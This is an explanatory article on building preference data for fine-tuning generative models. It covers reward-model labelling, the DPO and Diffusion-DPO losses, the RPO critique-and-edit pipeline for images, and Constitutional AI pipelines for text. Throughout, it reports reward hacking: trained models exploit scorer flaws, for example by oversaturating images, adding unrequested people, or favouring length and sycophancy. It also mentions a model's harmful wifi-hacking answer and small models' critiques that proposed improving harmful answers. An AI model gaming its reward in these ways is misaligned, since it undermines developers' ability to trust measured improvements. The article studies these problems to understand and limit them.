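# Building preference data from model-written critiques and edits to limit reward hacking and overfitting

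## What can go wrong when a reward model labels preference data?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of generative models, which write text or make images on request. By that stage, a model has learned from a very large body of examples to produce fluent prose or plausible pictures. Preference fine-tuning pushes it toward the outputs that people like better. The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt (the user's request) and two outputs, one marked as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. They also keep a frozen copy from before the fine-tuning, called the reference model, to measure how much the policy has changed.

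Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so preference data is often labeled by a reward model, which has learned from past comparisons to give any output a single score. In a critique-and-edit pipeline, one model describes what is wrong with an output and another corrects it, and the original and corrected versions form the preference pair. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a pipeline for text-to-image models in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (RPO). They argued that reward-model labels are opaque and make reward hacking and overfitting more likely. These are three separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

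### From scores to pairs

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Its makers usually fit it to human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two outputs, $r_1$ and $r_2$, into the probability that a person picks the first over the second:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. A score on its own therefore doesn't measure how good a response is.

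*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the now usual way to label preference data for language models, in which no person looks at the answers. Developers sample several answers to a prompt from the policy (often five), score them all with a reward model, keep the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discard the rest.

### The DPO loss

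The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

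Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reinforcement learning. The best policy for that objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which makes it impractical to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with the subscript $w$ for the chosen output and $l$ for the rejected one:

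$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

Here $\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the log-probability ratio of the chosen output, which measures how much likelier the policy makes that output than the reference model does, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected output. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. (The version for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, puts denoising errors in place of the log-probabilities.)

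For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair might have a log-probability ratio of +2 for the chosen output and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen output about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected output about 0.37 times. The scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The logistic function of 0.3 is about 0.574, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, both ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. So the policy has made a little progress on this pair, and the next step will widen the gap.

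The loss of 0.55 was calculated from four probabilities and one constant. The label only determined which output was treated as chosen and which as rejected. The loss is the same whether the chosen image won because its hands have the right number of fingers, because its sky is bluer, or because the reward model made a mistake. The label also doesn't record the size of the win, so a lead of a thousandth of a point and a lead of five points produce the same label.

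### Opacity

A reward model's score is opaque because it comes without a reason. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) built a small test set that pairs an intact image with a visibly defective one for each prompt, as judged by people. For a prompt asking for rubber-sole shoes and a wooden chair, HPS, a reward model fitted to human choices between images, gave the intact image 0.3293 and the defective image 0.3362. The usual routine would mark the defective image as chosen. The two scores don't show whether the defect made no difference or something else about the picture outweighed it. Two other scorers, an object detector and a model that checks the image against the prompt, each gave the two images identical scores.

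Nobody can tell from an opaque reward model's scores when it is wrong, though in principle it could always be right. An engineer who wants to audit a hundred thousand labels therefore has to judge the outputs afresh. Two independent samples also tend to differ in many ways at once, so a label alone doesn't show which differences explain the preference.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward model loses information by compressing human judgements of truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into one number. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can then get the same score. The score tends to reflect whatever is easy to measure, such as length, deferential formatting or high contrast. The authors call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It is more a way of organising other people's findings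 than a tested result, but it does indicate where to look for problems.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score, or the preference margin, without making the improvement it is supposed to measure. If an error in the scorer gives some kind of output a high score, training makes that kind of output more common, so the policy comes to exploit the error without intending to.

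*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a stand-in reward is hackable if some policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference model. Hacking in this sense leaves the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. The looser definition also covers training that helps less than the score suggests, and the reported cases include both kinds.

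In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator by reinforcement learning against their own reward model and tracked its score on PickScore, a separate reward model not used in training. Both scores rose at first, but late in training PickScore stalled or fell, and two patterns appeared in the images. The generator added people when the prompt hadn't asked for any, because the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. It also drifted toward an anime or illustrated look whenever the prompt didn't call for realism. The paper shows both patterns in selected images but doesn't report how often they occur.

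When Hong and colleagues trained an image model with HPS as the reward, its images became oversaturated. The colours grew vivid and then unreal, while the objects and their arrangement got worse. Training with the object detector as the reward led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Under every reward they tried, including a combination of HPS and the detector, the images showed distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or bodies that merged into one another.

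On their test set of 202 pairs, eight existing scorers rated the intact image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would get 50%. This suggests that training against scorers like these does very little to teach a model to draw a racket properly.

HPS training still improved realism on WISE, a benchmark that rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The HPS-trained model scored 0.45 for realism, compared with 0.36 for the untrained model. Adding a reward that penalises defects raised the score to 0.58. By this measure, HPS training helped but fell well short of the improvement that was possible, which fits the looser definition of hacking but not the strict one.

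Narrower rewards fail in more obvious ways. When He and colleagues ran a standard reinforcement-learning method with legible lettering as the only reward, it produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method for optimising an aesthetic score answered a request for a fly with a high-scoring picture that had no fly in it, and answered a request for dark images with almost black ones. That method adjusts the random noise from which each image starts and does not change the generator's weights, so these two cases show weaknesses in the scorers, not the effects of fine-tuning on a policy.

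In text, a reward model's errors are less visible, but they can also come from simple shortcuts. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if the longer answer wins 80% of the training comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and ignoring the prompt. Bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings can be shortcuts too. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) adds sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. *AutoRule* (2025) recounts a result in which reinforcement learning with length as the only reward performed about as well as with a trained reward model, which suggests that length alone can account for much of a learned reward.

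### Overfitting

Overfitting means learning quirks of one dataset or scorer that do not carry over to new prompts, models or judges. It can happen in the reward model, which may learn accidental patterns in its training comparisons, and again in the policy.

The sampling experiments of Xiao and colleagues show what the policy's version may look like. They raised the number of sampled answers per prompt from 5 to as many as 200, still pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The extra samples brought no steady gain, and one of their four models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, got worse on a standard set of 805 test questions. The results suggest that the problem lies with the choice of rejected answer, rather than with reward model errors that lift an answer to the top. When they trained on 21 different combinations of high-, middle- and low-scoring answers, the best results came from rejecting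 an answer about two standard deviations below the mean score instead of the lowest-scoring one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best combination won 48.18% of comparisons after a correction for length, about three percentage points more than the usual routine.

Pairing the extremes produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss they tracked, but also a weaker model. Fitting the training pairs better while answering new questions worse is a classic sign of overfitting, though they raise overfitting as a concern and don't show that it was the cause. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 answers is obviously flawed, so the policy can tell the pair apart without learning much about good answers. Still, no combination left a model worse than it had been before preference training.

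Overfitting to a scorer can raise its score while other measures fall. In Hong and colleagues' runs, training with the object detector raised the detector's score but lowered measures of human preference and aesthetics. Training with HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores, but the images matched their prompts less well. Some scores not used in training, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward.

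If a model improves according to only one scorer, it has overfit to that scorer. If its images are no better, it is also reward hacking, so the two problems overlap. Inspecting outputs for the training prompts can reveal reward hacking, but detecting overfitting requires something not used in training, such as new prompts or a different judge.

### Why DPO is not exempt

In all of the image cases above, the procedure queried the scorer repeatedly, which gave it many chances to find the scorer's errors. With DPO, the pairs are fixed before training starts and the loss contains no reward model, so one might expect it to be safe.

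A reward model can pass its biases to the policy through the labels. If it favours long answers, the chosen answers in its dataset will be longer on average, and the policy can lower its DPO loss by writing at length. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained one reward model in the standard way and another on extra comparisons that used answers borrowed from other prompts. In these comparisons, an answer to the actual prompt always beat a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers counted as a tie, so length and formatting became much less useful for predicting the winner. The second model was only modestly more accurate on a benchmark for reward models, at 84.15% against 80.61%. The difference was much larger between the DPO policies trained with the two models, with a length-corrected win rate of 52.49% for the second model's policy and 33.46% for the standard one's. Because that measure penalises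 length, which the extra comparisons also target, the gap probably overstates the method's benefit. But scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also rose, from 7.27 to 8.31.

Reward errors can also arise without a faulty labeller. DPO does not train a separate reward model. Instead, the policy defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is fitted to the preference pairs. Like an explicit reward model, this implicit reward can fit accidental features of the pairs, and any error directly affects the policy's behaviour. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which implicit rewards matched explicit reward models on familiar data but were on average 3% less accurate across five unfamiliar settings.

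In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation, the decline in quality under continued training, would show up in DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the policy moved away from the reference model, quality rose, peaked and fell. When $\beta$ let the policy move far, quality often peaked after training on only a quarter of the pairs. Adding a penalty for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

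They attribute this to the pairs leaving the policy badly under-determined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. The policy can therefore minimize it by splitting the probability evenly between A and B, or by putting all of it on C, which appears in no comparison.

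Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible outputs, so C is very large. In the worked example, ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, even though the first pair makes the chosen output less likely than it was before training. Falling likelihoods are not a fault in themselves, since quality at first improved as they fell in these experiments, but the loss does not control which outputs gain the lost probability.

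The larger models in the study degraded less, and the smallest relied most on length, so the results may overstate the problem for today's much larger models. But the gap in the loss does not depend on model size or on who made the pairs, so a critique-and-edit pipeline that trains with DPO, as RPO does, has the same gap.

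## How is a critique of an image turned into a preference pair?

RPO makes each preference pair from a single image. A critic describes where the image departs from its prompt, another model condenses the description into editing instructions, and an editor carries them out. A reward model then ranks the original and edited images, and the policy trains on the pair with a version of DPO for diffusion models. Zhao and colleagues used existing models as the critic, instruction writer, editor and reward model, without training any of them for the job. The original images come from an existing dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate any.

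One example is an image for the prompt "An old, and broken refrigerator, open door and empty." The fridge seems to have been too clean, and not empty. When GPT-4o was tried as an instruction writer, it kept proposing to add dust or dirt and remove the contents.

### The critic

The critic is LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Xiong and colleagues (2025) presented it in *LLaVA-Critic* as an open alternative to proprietary models such as GPT-4o for judging other models' answers in visual chat and detailed captioning. In those tasks it reviews text about a fixed image, whereas in RPO it reviews an image generated from a fixed prompt. A model that judges captions well may also critique generated images well, but this isn't guaranteed.

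Zhao and colleagues ask LLaVA-Critic to explain how the image deviates from its prompt, which words or phrases it depicts poorly, and what other problems it has, such as distortions or missing detail. For the refrigerator, a useful critique would mention the clean surfaces and the items on the shelves.

The request for other problems looks valuable, because Hong and colleagues found that many image scorers are barely sensitive to defects such as duplicated limbs. But RPO may lose much of that information at the next step, where the instruction writer must suggest changes that bring the image closer to its prompt. A prompt for a tennis player doesn't usually mention the number of arms, so if LLaVA-Critic reports a third arm, the instruction writer could reasonably leave it out.

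Zhao and colleagues also considered a more structured kind of critique. An earlier system called Rich Feedback marks the faulty regions of an image on a heatmap and flags the prompt words that the image fails to match. Its developers never released the model, but they released RichHF-18K, a dataset of 18,000 images annotated in this way. The images come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated pictures. Zhao and colleagues used 1,600 rows of RichHF-18K to compare possible components for their pipeline.

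### The instruction writer

A critique can run to several paragraphs, which is too much for an image editor to act on. A second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, therefore takes the image, prompt and critique and writes two or three edit instructions of at most eight words each. The instructions have to be concrete, so Zhao and colleagues' prompt to Qwen gives "Turn the red dog bright yellow" as a good example and "Make it colorful" as a bad one.

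Qwen also has to produce edits unless the image contains no relevant objects. Even an image that already matches its prompt gets two or three changes, which could easily make it worse.

For the refrigerator, Qwen wrote: "Add dust and scratches; replace contents with old food items." The dust and scratches suit an old, broken fridge, but the old food contradicts the prompt, which asks for an empty one. Zhao and colleagues still present this as a success, saying the instructions are helpful and strengthen three key aspects of the prompt.

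Given LLaVA-Critic's feedback on the same image, the other two open models tested suggested worse edits. LLaVA-v1.6 proposed cleaning off the dust and repairing the broken parts, which is close to the opposite of what the prompt asks for. Llama 3.2 Vision proposed a bright white fridge light, a brown floor and darker edges, none of which relates to the prompt.

A single picture isn't enough to show which model writes the best instructions, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the three by the scores of the edited images. They chose Qwen because its instructions led to the highest scores on HPSv2, a version of the HPS scorer, and on ImageReward, another reward model for generated images.

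### The editor

InstructPix2Pix pioneered image editing from written instructions, and later projects fine-tuned it on additional data. Zhao and colleagues found that these editors struggled with fine-grained changes. They usually produced an image that might score higher but looked fundamentally different from the original.

Redrawing the scene would defeat much of the purpose of editing, because the new image can differ from the original in as many ways as an independent sample could.

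The paper illustrates the problem with two pictures. For the first, which has the prompt "Mickey Mouse in a Superman outfit bodybuilding", GPT-4o's instructions were to correct the face and ears, show the Superman logo clearly, and add visible muscles or weights. InstructPix2Pix distorted the image. For the second, an Italian coastline in a surrealist style, the instructions were to add olive trees or Vespa scooters, include more architectural detail, and make the sea a deeper blue. InstructPix2Pix made hardly any of these fine changes.

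Zhao and colleagues instead used ControlNet, an addition to a diffusion model that lets an extra image guide the result. The guide is often a sketch or an outline of a pose, but in RPO it is the original image. ControlNet also runs in image-to-image mode, which starts from the original instead of from pure noise. Both choices keep the new image close to the original.

ControlNet receives the original prompt followed by the editing instructions. Zhao and colleagues report that including the prompt greatly improved both how well the edits followed the instructions and how well they preserved the rest of the picture. This is probably because ControlNet works with an ordinary text-to-image model, which treats its text input as a description of the finished picture, not as a command. For example, "Add dust and scratches" describes a texture without an object, and the prompt supplies the object,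 an old refrigerator with an open door.

For this refrigerator, though, the combined text describes a fridge that is empty and also contains old food, and ControlNet has no way to find out which is right.

Zhao and colleagues support their use of ControlNet with side-by-side pictures and pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4o. They ran the comparisons on a standard dataset for instruction-following edits and on their own test set, with and without the prompt in front of the instructions. They treat the editor as replaceable, and there are now good reasons to replace it. The weakness that led them to ControlNet is one of older editors. Newer systems such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image can make precise edits, and FLUX.1 Kontext was designed to stay consistent with a reference image.

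### Relabelling

The pipeline now has two images of a refrigerator, the original and the edited one. RPO has a reward model score both and marks the higher-scoring image as chosen, because the edit may not be an improvement. LLaVA-Critic may misinterpret the original image, Qwen may generate the wrong editing instruction, or ControlNet may spoil something that was fine. Zhao and colleagues note that a language model acting as a judge could score the images instead.

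On a test set reported as 16,000 images, about 60% of the edited images scored higher than their originals under ImageReward. This is a modest majority, since we would expect about 50% if the edits made no difference to quality on average. Some of the failures may be errors by ImageReward, which can score an original above an edit that improved it.

In the other 40% or so, RPO flips the pair, making the original the chosen image and the edited image the rejected one. If the same rate held for the 100,000 pairs that Zhao and colleagues used for training, the original would be the chosen image in around 40,000 of them.

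Relabelling can change which image is preferred, but it can't separate a good change from a bad one in the same edit. Suppose the edited refrigerator is dusty and scratched but full of old food. If ImageReward gives more weight to the dust, the edited image scores higher, and training pushes the policy toward fridges that are both older-looking and fuller. If ImageReward gives more weight to the food, the original scores higher, and training also pushes the policy away from the dust, even though the prompt called for it.

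Flipping keeps useful pairs that discarding would throw away, because a failed edit is still an example of something to avoid. The disadvantage is that the chosen image only has to be better than its partner, so a poor image is chosen if its edit is even worse.

*EditHF-1M* (2026) handled this differently when building preference pairs to train an image editor. Within each type of editing task, it ranked the pairs by the overall score of the chosen image and discarded the lower half, which left 18,000 pairs. This removes pairs in which the better image is still bad, but it requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't guarantee. RPO's relabelling avoids this problem because it only compares two images for the same prompt.

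Relabelling also means that the final label for which image is better still comes from a reward model, which matters for RPO's claim to make preference data less opaque.

### The Diffusion-DPO loss

The relabelled pair is then used as training data for Diffusion-DPO. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace et al., 2024) introduced this method to train image generators on pairs of images that people had compared.

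DPO requires the probability that the policy produces each output. This is easy to calculate for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to each successive token. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of $T$ steps. Many different sequences of intermediate images could lead to the same finished picture, and its probability depends on all of them. Preference datasets usually store only the finished picture.

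Zhao and colleagues explain how Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem. The derivation starts by applying the ordinary DPO loss to whole sequences of images, from pure noise to the finished picture. For each of the two pictures, it averages the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model over the sequences that could have produced that picture. The loss is hard to train on because this average is inside the logistic function.

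The function $-\log \sigma$ is convex (it curves upward), so by Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside it can only increase the result or leave it unchanged. The new expression is therefore an upper bound on the original loss, and training minimizes this bound. Each update can then use one randomly chosen denoising step, multiplied by $T$, instead of a full sequence.

It is still impractical to find out which intermediate images the policy would have passed through on its way to a given picture. Diffusion-DPO approximates them by adding random noise to the finished picture, which takes very little compute. The log-probability ratios then become differences between squared errors in predicting that noise.

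For the chosen image, define

$$g_w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^w, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t)\|^2$$

Here $x_t^w$ is the chosen image with noise added for step $t$, and $\epsilon^w$ is the noise itself. The reference model's guess at the noise is $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the policy's guess is $\epsilon_\theta$. (Both models also receive the prompt, which the notation leaves out.) So $g_w$ is the reference model's squared error minus the policy's. It is positive when the policy is better than the reference model at recovering the chosen image from noise. The same quantity for the rejected image is $g_l$. The loss is

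$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs, denoising steps and random noise. The constant $\beta$ has the same role as in ordinary DPO. The weight $\omega(\lambda_t)$ depends on $\lambda_t$, the ratio of image to noise at step $t$.

For example, suppose the three factors in front of the bracket multiply to 1,000, and the reference model has a squared error of 0.1000 on both noisy refrigerators. The policy's error is 0.0998 on the chosen one and 0.1001 on the rejected one. Then $g_w$ is 0.0002, $g_l$ is −0.0001, and the scaled margin is $1{,}000 \times 0.0003 = 0.3$. The loss is about 0.55, as in the earlier text example. Differences in denoising error can be very small, which helps explain why Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5,000 when 0.1 is a common value for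 language models.

Like its counterpart for text, the loss can stay the same even if the policy gets worse at denoising both images. For example, errors of 0.1001 on the chosen image and 0.1004 on the rejected one would give the same margin.

The formula does not include the critique or the editing instructions. They affect training only through the edited image they helped produce.

Zhao and colleagues applied this loss to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. They first trained each model with Diffusion-DPO on 100,000 human comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, and then continued with 100,000 RPO pairs, so RPO data supplements human preferences in these experiments. A later version of the paper presents the method as one for visual generative models in general, but its main experiments use the same two generators.

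### Does the critique improve the instructions?

The critic would be unnecessary if a capable vision-language model could write edit instructions directly from an image such as the refrigerator. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the instruction writer and ControlNet as the editor, varying only the information GPT-4o used to write the instructions. In the one-step version, it received the image and the prompt. In the two-step version, it wrote its own critique before the instructions. In the third version, it received the Rich Feedback annotations, and in the fourth, a critique from LLaVA-Critic. Three reward models (ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore) then scored the edited images.

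GPT-4o wrote better instructions in one step than it did from its own critique, which surprised Zhao and colleagues. Its instructions were much better than in either case when it worked from LLaVA-Critic's critique.

The paper compares its approach to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The two-step version most closely matches that idea, but it made the edits worse. Critiques from a different model improved them. These results support using LLaVA-Critic, but not the more general claim that putting a critique before an edit improves the edit.

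The different prompts given to the two critics might also explain LLaVA-Critic's advantage. GPT-4o had to write a couple of sentences of feedback and the editing instructions in a single reply. LLaVA-Critic only had to write the critique, and it was given detailed directions to look for deviations from the image's prompt, badly represented phrases and visual defects. GPT-4o might have written a more useful critique under the same conditions.

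The Rich Feedback result is also in some doubt. Its annotations label individual words in the image's prompt with a 0 or a 1. A word that the image fails to match is marked by a 1 according to the prompt for GPT-4o, but by a 0 according to the prompt for the open instruction writers. If Zhao and colleagues used the same annotations with both prompts without converting them, one prompt had the labels backwards, and the instruction writer would have tried to fix the parts of the image that were already right. Rich Feedback may therefore be a better source of instructions than it appears.

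### Do higher-scoring edits make better training pairs?

Zhao and colleagues picked the critic and the instruction writer based on the reward scores of the edited images. The edited images are only a means of producing training data, so this assumes that higher-scoring edits make better training pairs.

A smaller training test on 1,400 prompts gives some evidence about this. It compares models trained on pairs from each of the four sources:

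| Source of the feedback | ImageReward after training |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step | 0.0684 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | 0.1675 |
| Rich Feedback | 0.1634 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.2209 |

LLaVA-Critic fits the assumption. Its critiques led to the best edits, and the model trained on the resulting pairs scored highest.

The two GPT-4o rows seem to contradict the idea that higher-scoring edits make better training data. One-step instructions produced higher-scoring edits than two-step instructions, but the model trained on the two-step pairs scored 0.099 higher. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.105 gain in ImageReward score from training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 human comparisons in the main experiments.

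Two sources can swap places by 0.099 between the editing test and the training test, which is nearly twice LLaVA-Critic's lead of 0.053 over the two-step version. LLaVA-Critic's first place in both tests therefore isn't strong evidence that edit scores predict the value of the training data. For someone choosing a critic, it matters more that LLaVA-Critic has the best result in the table, which the training test measured directly.

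Relabelling is one plausible reason for the mismatch. A failed edit lowers the average score of the edited images, but it can still make a good pair once the labels are flipped. Suppose one instruction writer improves every image slightly, while another greatly improves half of the images and ruins the rest. The second writer's edits may have the lower average score, but each of its pairs has an obvious difference in quality. The images in the first writer's pairs differ so little that small errors in the reward model could determine many of the labels.

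The content of the edits may matter too. Zhao and colleagues observe that, for the refrigerator, GPT-4o's one-step instructions strengthened only two parts of the prompt, "old" and "empty", while the two-step instructions strengthened three. If that pattern were common, the two-step pairs would cover more of what prompts ask for, even with lower-scoring edits. But one example is very weak evidence, and with only four sources in a small test, chance could also explain the reversal.

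In experiments on text by Xiao and colleagues, training on the pairs with the widest score gaps did not produce the best policy, which is another reason for doubt.

A more direct test would keep the original images, critic, instruction writer and editor the same. Researchers could sort the finished pairs by how much the edit raised the score, train one model on the top half and another on the bottom half, and compare the two on new prompts. Until someone runs this test, the choice of Qwen as instruction writer has less support than the choice of LLaVA-Critic as critic. Qwen's edits scored highest, but the GPT-4o rows suggest that a writer whose edits scored lower could still have produced better training data.

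## How are critiques turned into preference pairs for text?

A language model can both criticise and rewrite an answer, so a text pipeline doesn't need the separate instruction writer and editor that RPO uses for images. The idea goes back to Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, but the original method didn't turn critiques into preference pairs. Developers began doing that later, once DPO had made it easy to train on pairs.

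### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a model less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app with the invented name VeryEasyHack.

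They then asked the model to identify how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It replied that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy, advised against it and warned of legal trouble.

The "constitution" is a set of 16 principles, each with a critique request and a revision request. Some cover harm in general and others cover particular kinds. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, choosing a principle at random for each round. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising a reward model's harmlessness score, although the improvement was harder to see by reading them. Helpfulness scores fell over the course of the revisions.

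Bai and colleagues then used supervised training to teach a fresh model to imitate the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. They left out the answer recommending VeryEasyHack, so the training data never paired a better answer with a worse one.

The preference labels came from a second stage. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, neither a revision of the other, and a separate feedback model judged which was less harmful according to a principle. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used that model for reinforcement learning.

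Their labels also held more information than the ones DPO normally uses. When the feedback model answered without writing out its reasoning, the labels were the probabilities it gave to each option, which worked much better than recording only the winner.

### Revising with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without a critique. They scored both kinds of revision with a reward model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for smaller models, but the critique made almost no difference for larger ones.

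Bai and colleagues found that critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. They kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, which is a weak argument if the critiques are often wrong.

A likely reason for the effect of size is that the revision request already lists the kinds of harm to remove. A capable model can use that list to find what is wrong with the wifi answer, while a weaker one may do better if it spells out the problem first. If so, the test provides little evidence about faults that nobody can list in advance, such as a wrong step in a proof.

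How well self-critique works depends on more than model size. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after disabling the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. On 90 harmful prompts, the two Llama-based models' answers became much less harmful after revision. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved less, mostly because they failed to identify the harm when critiquing their answers. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

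The step that disabled refusals may explain why some model families seem to be worse critics. It lowered Qwen-2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, barely above chance, but lowered the Llama-based models' accuracy by less than one point. The study also has no condition without a critique, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

Small models can also have problems with the revisions. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge and DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, dropped from 6.05 to 5.46, and some answers ended with polite goodbyes repeated in a loop.

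Zhang traced the loops to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. This looks like overfitting to a quirk of the revisions. Zhang blames the model's small size, but tested only one size. Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to clean the text before training. Training then ran smoothly, but the follow-up doesn't report whether the finished model still loops.

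### From a revision to a pair

Turning the wifi example into a preference pair takes very little extra work:

- **Prompt:** a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
- **First answer:** use VeryEasyHack.
- **Critique:** this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
- **Revision:** advice not to do it, with a warning about the law.
- **Pair:** the revision is chosen and the first answer is rejected.

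Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a pipeline in which Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions. Half of the roughly 42,600 prompts were used for supervised training on the revisions, and the other half for preference pairs. The revision was always the chosen answer in a pair, and no reward model or judge checked the labels.

Always labeling the revision as chosen makes the label easy to explain, but no later step checks for bad revisions. Hugging Face found that the self-critique sometimes missed violations, especially with small models. Revisions could also open with a phrase such as "sure, here is a revised response", so Hugging Face added worked examples to the prompt to discourage this. If the phrase had stayed in, it would have appeared only in chosen answers, and the policy could have lowered its DPO loss by copying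 it.

In a small test, training on the preference pairs added no measurable benefit. Hugging Face gave ten harmful prompts to a model trained on the revisions alone and to one also trained on the pairs. Both avoided harmful answers on all ten prompts, and on five when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) was added. A baseline trained without the revisions avoided them on five prompts without the jailbreak and one with it. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the pairs, but most of the improvement here came from imitating the revisions.

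### Refined DPO

*Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) added a check on the preference labels. A teacher model, Mixtral, writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. An external reward model, which is a general language model prompted to give a score, then scores both versions, and a smaller student model trains on the pair.

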